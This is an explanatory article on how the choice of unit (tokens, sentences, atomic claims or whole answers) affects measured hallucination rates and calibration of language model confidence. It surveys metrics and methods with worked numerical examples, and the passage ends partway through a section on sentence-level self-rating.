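# Choosing the unit of assertion when measuring language model confidence: tokens, sentences, claims or whole answers

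## Answers, assertions and confidence: the background

A language model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a piece of its text is correct. The unit of assertion is the piece of text that receives one confidence score and one verdict of right or wrong. It may be a token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at one step), a sentence, an atomic claim (a statement that should carry a single fact and make sense without the surrounding text), or an answer (everything that the model returns to one prompt). Researchers who study hallucination, a model's production of false or unsupported statements as if they were true, use all four units. Their choice affects how often a model appears to hallucinate and how reliable its confidence appears.

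Older machine learning systems did not raise this problem. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs picks from a fixed list of labels, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picked. Free text has no such list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that many different strings can express the same answer, and that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. The difficulty is mild when replies are short. If a model replies "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, the whole answer is a single claim, but a reply of several sentences usually makes more than one.

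### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

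Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) start from this product in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* and warn against reading it as the chance that the answer is right.

Adding tokens lowers a text's probability, but the longer text need not be any less true. Four tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.81, while forty such tokens give 0.13. Wording also affects the probability, because a model that is sure of a fact can still divide its probability among several ways of phrasing it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that a low token probability may therefore reflect a choice of words rather than doubt about the meaning.

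Token probabilities can also be too high, because each one depends on the text before it. Once a model's reasoning has reached a wrong number, the model is likely to assign that number a high probability as the answer. Ma and colleagues measured this effect on GSMHard, a set of mathematical word problems. Qwen3-8B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, solved 81% of them. The average gap between its accuracy and the probability of its answer tokens was 0.19, the same gap that a probability of 1 on every answer, right or wrong, would produce.

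The same procedure explains why long answers mix true and false statements. A biography requires many separate facts, some common in the model's training text and some rare. When it reaches the birth year, the model might give one year a probability of 40% and another 35%. It draws one year, and the finished sentence sounds equally confident whichever year it drew. The model could leave the year out, but Hu and colleagues argue that the usual tests, which mark answers only as right or wrong, reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

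Errors also build up as the text grows. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models tasks such as multiplying matrices, where only one long output is correct and a program can check every element. The models were more accurate early in an output than late. When 15% of the earlier elements were wrong, about half of the later ones were correct.

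### One biography at four units

Suppose that a model returns the following text about a chemist (invented here):

> Elena Varga was a Hungarian chemist. She was born in Szeged in 1931 and studied in Vienna. She later taught in Zurich, wrote a textbook on dyes and died in 1998.

The first sentence contains two atomic claims, that Varga was Hungarian and that she was a chemist. The second contains three, about her birthplace, her birth year and her studies in Vienna. The third contains another three, about Zurich, the textbook and her death. Seven of the eight claims are true, but the birth year is false because Varga was born in 1921.

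| Unit | Units in the answer | Units with the error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | about 40 | 1 | about 2.5% |
| Atomic claim | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Sentence | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same text and the same mistake. (The token count depends on how a model's vocabulary cuts up words, and the first row assumes that the wrong year fits in one token.)

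Confidence depends on the unit in the same way. A model could be nearly certain that Varga was a chemist but unsure of the year of birth. A sensible estimate of the chance that the whole passage is free of error would then be low. We therefore have to specify what the model is confident in. In the formal definition that Hu and colleagues use, confidence is a function s(x, a) that approximates the probability that a particular answer *a* is correct for a question *x*, so it can't be computed without an *a*. They distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which is the spread of a model's belief over all possible answers to *x*. We can ask how uncertain a model is about Varga's birth year before it has named one, but we can ask how confident it is only about a particular year.

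Some units are too small to be judged true or false, such as the word "in" in Varga's biography. Amit and colleagues use the example of a matrix in which one element should be 135. Judging each character or token separately would give partial credit to the wrong answer −130, while judging the whole matrix at once would hide that most of the other elements may be right. They therefore judge the smallest part that has its own meaning, which here is one number. Commas separate the numbers in a matrix, but prose has no equivalent markers between its smallest meaningful parts.

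Real answers show the same spread as the invented one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had several models write short biographies and used a language model to check each unit against Wikipedia. The biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 80 words, between four and five sentences and about 22 claims. The checker found support for 72% of the claims and 46% of the sentences. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the claim figure leaves out claims that the checker classed as subjective, while the sentence figure includes every sentence. But most of the difference arises because, as in Varga's case, one false claim makes a sentence count as unsupported even if it also contains several true ones.

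### Split, score, aggregate

According to Bouchard and colleagues, most methods for long answers split the answer into units, give each unit a confidence score, and then combine those scores into one score for the answer. A method that only highlights doubtful claims can stop after scoring the units, and a method that scores the answer directly doesn't need to split it.

A simple program can split an answer into sentences. Splitting it into claims, or decomposition, usually takes a second language model, the decomposer. Bouchard and colleagues instructed theirs to write one independent fact per line, normally as subject, verb and object, with names in place of pronouns. "She was born in 1931" is useless to someone who does not know who "she" is, so the decomposer should write "Elena Varga was born in 1931". Researchers disagree about how finely to divide an answer, and eight is one of several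 reasonable counts of the claims about Varga.

The score for a unit can come from several sources. The oldest is token probability, which averages or multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote in that unit. This works directly for a token, a sentence or an answer, but is harder to apply to a claim. "Elena Varga was born in 1931" never appeared in the answer in that form, so it has no token probabilities of its own. Amit and colleagues object to claim extraction partly because it separates the confidence signal from the text that produced it.

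Sampling consistency estimates confidence from how often a statement recurs when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. In the simplest version in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), the confidence in a claim is the fraction of new answers that support it. If 10 of 20 biographies of Varga give 1931, the score is 0.5. A variant excludes answers that do not mention the matter. If six of the other ten biographies give a different year and four give none, the score becomes 10 out of 16, or about 0.63. Both versions measure stability, so a mistake that the model repeats in every answer scores 1.

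Verbalized confidence is the model's own statement of how confident it is. It can be a number or, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a hedging phrase that a researcher then interprets. Bouchard and colleagues offered their models six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". In a related method, P(true), researchers ask the model whether a claim is true or false and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. The remaining source is a trained probe, a small classifier that researchers fit on labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's internal activity.

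None of these sources of confidence is best in every case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training on human feedback can make token probabilities match accuracy less closely, and that for models trained this way, a stated number can be the better guide. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which one appears better can depend on how one measures, even on the same answers. The choice of source is also separate from the choice of unit, since one can ask a model to rate a claim, a sentence or an answer. A comparison that changes both at once therefore cannot show which of them made the difference.

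For the third step, suppose that a method gives 0.5 to each of the two dates in Varga's biography and 0.9 to each of the other six claims. The mean of the eight scores is 0.80, the minimum is 0.5, the product is 0.13, and the geometric mean (the eighth root of the product) is 0.78. Which of these should count as the confidence in the answer depends on what "correct" means for an answer, and defining that requires some tools first.

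### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct, so about 80% of units scored 0.8 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is 70% confident and wrong 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Hu and colleagues stress, but it still makes many mistakes.

Three measures recur in this literature. Varga's eight claims are enough to calculate each one by hand, but a real evaluation needs thousands of claims.

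Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across units grouped by confidence, with each gap weighted by the size of its group. The six claims at 0.9 are all correct, so their gap is 0.1. One of the two dates at 0.5 is correct, so their gap is zero. The ECE is therefore 6/8 × 0.1 + 2/8 × 0 = 0.075.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct unit and 0 for an incorrect one. Six claims contribute 0.1² each and the two dates 0.5² each, for a total of 0.56 and a mean of 0.07. Lower values are better for both measures.

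AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct unit scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the seven correct claims, six score above the false year and one, the year of death, ties with it, so the AUROC is 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

ECE and AUROC can disagree completely, as two changes to the scores show:

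| Scores for the eight claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six claims, 0.5 for the two dates | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.795 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.875 for every claim | 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Dividing the scores by ten doesn't change the order of the claims, so the AUROC stays the same, but the scores are now far too low as probabilities. The constant score in the last row exactly matches the true rate of seven in eight, but it doesn't help anyone decide which claim to check.

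The second row has a close counterpart in practice. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested builds a network linking each claim to the sampled answers that support it, then scores the claims by PageRank, a measure of how central a point is in a network. On the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, this method reached an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.71. A simpler score, the average strength with which the sampled answers support the claim, reached 0.79 and 0.12. The two methods rank claims about equally well, but PageRank has a much higher ECE because it divides a total of 1 among all the points in the network. With some 66 distinct claims and around ten answers, a typical claim gets little more than 0.01.

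Bad calibration is often easier to fix than bad ranking. Isotonic regression, for example, uses labelled examples to fit a non-decreasing curve that converts raw scores into observed accuracies. Ma and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B-Thinking's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.19 to 0.034. Because the curve never moves a lower score above a higher one, it does little to correct scores that rank the units in the wrong order.

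AUROC hides a choice of its own. One can pool the units from all answers, or compare only units from the same answer. A model may score every claim about a famous chemist above every claim about an obscure one, which produces a good pooled AUROC, and yet give no hint of which claim about the obscure chemist is false. Amit and colleagues report both. Within single outputs, the AUROC for the smallest elements lay between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, in places no better than chance. (Their names for the pooled and within-answer versions, macro- and micro-AUROC, are a little unlucky, because other papers use "macro" for anything measured on the whole answer.)

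### Two things called "answer-level"

An answer-level verdict on Varga's biography can take two forms. The first is the share-correct score, the fraction of an answer's claims that are correct, which some papers call factual precision. The biography scores 87.5%. The second is whether all the claims are correct, and by this standard the biography is incorrect. The answer error rate is based on the second verdict. It is the fraction of answers with at least one error, or in some studies at least one major error.

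*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses the share-correct meaning. The label of an answer with N claims is (1/N) × (y₁ + … + y_N), where each y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so it can be a fraction between 0 and 1. By this definition, a confidence of 0.875 in Varga's biography is exactly right. But an editor who means to print the text unread needs every claim to be true, so for that editor the label is 0 and the same confidence is badly overconfident. Two studies can therefore both report "answer-level calibration" and measure different things.

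Each meaning requires a different way of combining claim scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their mean is the expected share of correct claims, 0.80 for Varga, whether or not errors tend to occur together. The chance that every claim is correct is the product of the scores, 0.13, if errors are independent. Even if they aren't, this chance can't exceed the smallest score, 0.5, because the claim with that score must also be correct.

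Bouchard and colleagues compared several rules for combining scores. The simple mean did best overall, while the minimum lowered the correlation between confidence and grade by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. However, the grade was itself the mean of the unit verdicts, which favors the simple mean. The comparison does not show which rule best identifies answers with no errors, and Bouchard and colleagues accept that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

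The distance between the two meanings grows with length. If each of n claims is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the answer is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a claim error rate of 5%, an answer of 8 claims contains an error 34% of the time. This rises to about 72% at 25 claims, slightly more than the 80-word Gemini biographies contained, and to above 99% at 100 claims. Errors in real answers tend to cluster, which usually makes the true figure lower, so the formula is more useful as a reference point than as a forecast. The all-correct standard is strict because, by the same formula, the claim error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%, or one false claim in roughly 240, for nine in ten answers of 25 claims to be free of error.

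## The case for measuring confidence token by token

A language model computes probabilities only for tokens as it writes, so scoring any larger unit takes a further step. Training moves each token's probability towards how often that token follows similar text. Some theory also links good next-token prediction to calibration over meanings.

Token scores therefore take little extra time to compute. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) found in *Kernel Token Contradiction* that scores based on token probability or entropy added about 2.7% to the time a model took to write its answer. Basic token scores also need no decomposer. Systems that extract claims and look each one up are much slower. One sentence can yield tens of claims that each require several searches, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

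Defenders also argue that token scores locate doubt more precisely. A low score for the sentence "She was born in Szeged in 1931 and studied in Vienna" doesn't show which of its three claims is in doubt, while a low score for the token "1931" shows that it is the year. Each token's score is also available as soon as the model writes the token, so software can act before the answer is complete.

In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested how early a useful score is available. They computed a score for each token from the model's raw outputs (the numbers that it converts into probabilities), averaged the few highest, and stopped the model once that set was stable. On CoQA, a question-answering test, Qwen3.5-4B wrote an average of 16.3 tokens instead of 19.4, and the AUROC fell only from 0.793 to 0.791. Averaging three to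 ten tokens worked well there, while questions about medical records needed 20 to 50. The answers were short, so stopping early saved only a few tokens. We can't infer from this result whether the opening of a long biography predicts errors near its end.

All these scores require access to the model's internal numbers, which many commercial services withhold or limit.

### From one token to many

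Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a token's probability, because logarithms turn a long product of probabilities into a sum. A token with a probability of 0.98 has a log-probability of −0.02, and one with a probability of 0.40 has a log-probability of −0.92.

Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives three birth years probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy is 1.08. If the model instead gives 0.40 to the first year and splits the remaining 0.60 evenly among sixty others, the entropy rises to 3.13, although the log-probability of the first year is still −0.92.

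There are several ways to get from tokens to a longer piece of text. One can multiply the probabilities or take their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so a higher perplexity means less confidence. Three invented texts show how these measures behave:

| Text | Product | Geometric mean | Perplexity | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens: one at 0.40, the rest at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
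| 20 tokens: one at 0.40, the rest at 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 70 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The product gives its lowest score to the third text, which contains no doubtful token, because seventy small reductions outweigh one large one. The geometric mean corrects this, but it rates the second text well above the first, even though both contain the same uncertain year, because fourteen additional confident tokens raise the mean. The lowest token probability avoids this problem, but a longer text is more likely to contain an improbable token for some harmless reason.

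### Correcting for length

Both problems appear in real outputs. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertainty scores changed with output length in translation, summarization and mathematics problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on the product of token probabilities rose steeply with length, while perplexity and average entropy, which are supposed to remove the effect of length, fell. Translation quality hardly depended on length in most of the tests, so for translation these trends were mostly artificial.

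Their correction is a straight line. They take a set of outputs y with uncertainty scores u and fit

û(y) = α|y| + β

where |y| is the length of the output. The corrected score is u − û, or how much more uncertain the model was than it usually is at that length. Fitting this line requires no labels.

Some effects of length are real, though. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, probably because harder problems take more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use graded examples to fit a second line, q̂, that predicts quality from length. The corrected score becomes u − û − q̂, which removes the artificial effect of length and restores the real one.

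They evaluated the scores by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. On translation, by one standard quality metric, the correction raised the result by 0.09 for the product and 0.05 for perplexity. On GSM8K, it raised the result by 0.09 for perplexity and did not improve it for the product. A score based on the similarity of repeated samples gained almost nothing on either task, as expected, because it had little length trend to correct. A straight-line correction may be too simple for long reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in stages.

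Reasoning models' wrong answers are often longer than their right ones, so a score can predict errors well just by tracking length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results with and without a control for length. Its method reads the model's internal activity to map four kinds of doubt, such as ambiguity and missing information, onto each token of the reasoning. A score that combines this signal with average token entropy beat established methods with and without the control.

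### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

Even with the effect of length removed, one objection is that a token's probability mixes doubt about the facts with the choice of wording. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a price, where probability split between "$1,699" and "$1,499" reflects uncertainty about a fact, while a split between "an" and "the" soon after reflects only a choice of phrasing.

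In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of doubt. A model may be unsure which claim to make next (a person's year of graduation or field of study) or which words to use ("art" or "painting"), but only doubt about which fact is right ("painting" or "sculpture") is evidence of a possible error.

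Measuring confidence in a claim from token probabilities requires finding the tokens that express it. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to extract the claims from a paragraph and identify the words behind each one. Because the model sometimes rephrased those words, they looked for the sentence that shared the longest string with its output. They took the geometric mean of the matched tokens' probabilities as the confidence in the claim, and used GPT-4 to check the claim against Wikipedia. This mapping from claims to tokens is rough because two claims from one sentence can get the same tokens and so the same score.

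Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities themselves. Their method, LitCab, adds one small layer that adjusts the model's raw score for every possible token. They trained this layer on correct and incorrect outputs. With Llama2-7B, LitCab cut the ECE on short factual questions from 0.171 to 0.101. For claims in biographies, the ECE fell only slightly, from 0.169 to 0.166.

Fadeeva and colleagues kept the mapping from claims to words and changed what they computed from the words. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), starts from the ten most probable candidates at each position, including the word that the model wrote. They put each candidate in place of that word and pass both versions to a small language-inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A candidate that implies the original has the same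 meaning, while one that contradicts it states a different fact of the same type. They treat any other candidate as the start of a different claim and leave it out. The score for a word w is

CCP(w) = P(E) / (P(E) + P(C))

where P(E) is the total probability of the candidates with the same meaning, including w itself, and P(C) is the total for those that contradict it.

Invented probabilities for three words from Elena Varga's biography show what this changes:

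| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicts | Different claim | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "taught" (0.50) | "lectured" (0.40) | none | "lived" (0.10) | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1.00 |
| "Szeged" (0.45) | none | "Budapest" (0.15) | "1931" (0.40) | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
| "1931" (0.40) | none | other years (0.60) | none | 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40 |

The three words have similar raw probabilities, but after the correction only the year looks seriously doubtful. Words such as "the" and "in" automatically get a score of 1. Confidence in a claim is the product of its words' scores, and uncertainty is 1 minus that product.

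On English biographies written by four models and labelled by an automatic fact-checker, CCP reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, which was 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the best alternative for each model. Its weakest result was for GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per token. On 100 claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the other confidence scores and 0.72 for the fact-checker, which had access to Wikipedia. With so few claims, the lead over the fact-checker could easily be chance. CCP also beat plain token probability in Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

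Only part of the original case for tokens applies to CCP, because CCP needs a decomposer (GPT-4 in these experiments) and a way to match claims to words. The matching failed for about 5% of the claims from one model. Fadeeva and colleagues tested only how well CCP ranks claims, so its scores still need calibration before anyone can read them as probabilities.

The 2024 results come from older models, but CCP has held up. Dentan and colleagues compared it with newer and simpler methods on 16 models and four European languages, and it still had the best overall AUROC. It was also slow, adding 46% to the time needed to write the answer even on a graphics processor. (Fadeeva and colleagues had measured 3% to 8% on different hardware, without counting the extraction of claims.)

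Dentan and colleagues' method replaces the language-inference model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that can stand in for each other, such as "699" and "499", tend to have the same neighbors, so the method treats shared neighbors as a sign that two candidates contradict each other. It adds 5.6% to the writing time without a graphics processor. On average, 78% of the claims it flags most strongly are false, compared with 69% for CCP, measured up to the point where each method has caught a fifth of all false claims.

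The objection about doubt over wording is correct, but in one of their tests, removing this noise improved the detection of false claims only modestly. The plain token distribution had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.452, and adding information about contradictions raised it to at most 0.476. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that a method flags.

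### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to recognize false details from the model's internal activity instead of from token probabilities. They chose to detect entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens and a checker can look it up. A claim often has no such boundaries, and it may not be clear what the claim is until the sentence ends.

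The researchers had models write long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which had access to web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The last two labels both counted as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate test on passages with 904 deliberate errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. These labelling errors affect both how the probes are trained and how their accuracy is measured.

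The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

for each token. Here h is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state near its last layer, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

A marked entity often includes correct tokens as well as the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last token may be wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to using the highest token score in each entity. One high score is enough to flag an entity as false, so every token in a true entity must score low. The final evaluation also uses each entity's highest token score.

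These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, one of the comparison methods, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups.

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
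| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematics tests. Their advantage was greatest on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, training on long answers instead lowered scores by less than 0.05.

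The probes also worked across models. When Obeso and colleagues ran a probe from one model on text that another had written, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. One expensive set of labels can therefore serve several models, but the score is harder to interpret as confidence, because the probe has no access to the internal states of the model that wrote the text. It must be detecting something about the text, or about information encoded in the reading model.

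For now the probes miss too many errors for high-stakes use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the best probes caught about 70% of the false entities in long answers. They can also miss false links between real entities. If Varga had studied in Graz, for example, "studied in Vienna" would be false even though it contains no invented name.

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop an answer midway. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping whenever a token's score crossed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

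### Short answers and long answers

Probes need training data. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared methods that don't, using twelve open models that answer questions about images. They grouped the results by the expected length of the answer and measured how well each method's score predicted whether the whole answer was correct. Kernel language entropy, the strongest sampling method, measures how far the meanings of ten sampled answers diverge. P(true) uses the model's own judgment of its answer.

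| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Average token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

On short answers, token entropy almost matches the best method with less than a fifth of the computation. A short answer contains little besides the fact being asked for, so uncertainty about a token usually reflects uncertainty about the answer. On multiple-choice questions, ten sampled answers had only about two distinct meanings or fewer, which leaves sampling methods little variation to measure.

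This result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 98–2, which hides most of the model's uncertainty. Seifi and colleagues kept the answer written at 0.1 but ran the model again at 1 to measure entropy, which raised the AUROC on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. The second run is necessary because a different token at any step changes all the later probabilities. Token scores therefore require some extra computation when a system writes at low temperature.

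On long answers, the same score falls to 0.57, not far above guessing. A long answer can be wrong in many places, or wrong because it leaves something out, and a single token's entropy is weak evidence of either problem. The average AUROC of token entropy also stayed at 0.67 to 0.68 from the smallest models to the largest, while that of P(true) rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Seifi and colleagues therefore suggest using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. This combination matched the average AUROC of kernel language entropy, 0.74, with about a fifth of the computation.

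The weak result on long answers came from predicting one verdict for the whole text, so it doesn't test whether a token score can locate an error. When Obeso and colleagues judged each entity separately, perplexity reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.76 on long answers, even without a probe. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but part of the failure on long answers probably comes from relying on a single token to assess several paragraphs.

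## The case for measuring confidence sentence by sentence

When a long answer is scored sentence by sentence, each score covers much less text. Sentences also have visible boundaries, which claims lack, and a program such as spaCy, which Bouchard and colleagues used, splits the same text the same way every time. Readers see the same sentences that were scored, so they can check, rewrite or delete a doubtful one in place. If a decomposer has reworded a claim, they first have to find the words it came from.

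Scoring sentences also takes less computation than scoring claims, because an answer has fewer of them. One method that Bouchard and colleagues considered compares every unit in an answer with every unit in ten sampled answers. At about 25 claims per answer, that takes 10 × 25² = 6,250 comparisons, roughly 25 times as many as with sentences. They left out the claim version because of the computation required.

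This saving matters little unless a checker can judge several facts at once. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model that checks a whole sentence against a document. Some of its training documents supported all but one of a sentence's facts, which taught the model to reject such sentences. On a benchmark of ten datasets with human labels, it matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost, without first splitting sentences into claims. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *Enoki*, likewise found that direct checks of whole sentences can compete with newer methods that split them. Both results concern checking text against evidence, but measuring the accuracy of a confidence score requires the same kind of verdict.

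### Context inside and outside the sentence

A sentence keeps qualifications next to the statement they qualify. If Varga's biography said "She probably studied in Vienna until 1953", a decomposer that wrote "Elena Varga studied in Vienna" would drop both the doubt and the date. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore requires its decomposer to preserve negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". Its method is claim-based but still begins by dividing the answer into sentences.

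However, some context lies outside the sentence, such as who "she" is. The decomposer in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also works on one sentence at a time, but it is also given the two sentences before and the two after. Rykov and colleagues tried a program that replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. This raised detection scores by 1 to 3 points out of 100 on three tests and made almost no difference on three others, where it sometimes inserted the wrong name.

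### Testing a sentence against further answers

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored each sentence by how consistent it was with other answers sampled from the same model. The method needs only the model's output text. They reasoned that the answers should be consistent about facts the model has learned, while invented details should vary from one answer to the next.

The model first writes the answer under test, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at a higher temperature. A language model then checks whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and a sentence's hallucination score is its average across the new answers.

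Suppose that 10 of 20 new biographies of Varga give 1931 as her birth year, but only eight of those also mention both Szeged and Vienna. Only eight then support the whole sentence "She was born in Szeged in 1931 and studied in Vienna", so it scores 12/20, or 0.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.4. The two biographies that leave out a city count against the sentence as much as those that give another year. A version that needs less compute uses a language-inference classifier and divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and support. This calculation leaves out the probability that the texts are neutral towards each other, so it should penalize omissions less.

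To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. People labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, 33% as having minor inaccuracies and 40% as having major ones. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate and accurate sentences, respectively. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label.

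| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.730 | 0.270 | none |
| Average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.875 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference classifier | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no question | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

The values in the first column are all high because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. A harder test was to find the majorly inaccurate sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not invented entirely. The yes-or-no version scored 0.53 on this test, compared with 0.39 for the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities and 0.30 for chance. Sentences by newer models are also harder to judge. For five newer models, the best sentence scorers that Bouchard and colleagues tried reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72, lower than those for claims.

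Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, adapted the idea to measure a model's uncertainty about a whole question. Earlier methods compared complete answers with each other, but long answers to the same question tend to look similar even when their details differ. LUQ therefore splits each answer into sentences and uses a classifier to compute how well another answer r′ supports a sentence s:

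support(s, r′) = P(entailment) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

The confidence in an answer is the average of this value over the answer's sentences and over all the other answers. SelfCheckGPT scores only the original answer, while LUQ repeats the calculation for every answer and averages the results. If three answers have confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the uncertainty about the question is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

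The researchers tested six models on biographies that averaged more than 200 words. The correlation between uncertainty and the share of correct claims ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where −1 would be perfect. This was slightly stronger than the correlation for SelfCheckGPT's classifier version on every model, and a variant of LUQ that used claims instead of sentences had a slightly stronger correlation still. Discarding the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty raised GPT-3.5's average share of correct claims from 68% to 75%. These results show that averaged sentence scores can be used to separate more accurate biographies from less accurate ones, but they don't establish that a low score identifies a false sentence within a biography.

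### Training a model to rate its own sentences

Both methods need many extra answers. In *LoVeC*, which has the same lead author as LUQ, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They chose sentences over claims to avoid splitting answers into claims and because people find the output easier to interpret.

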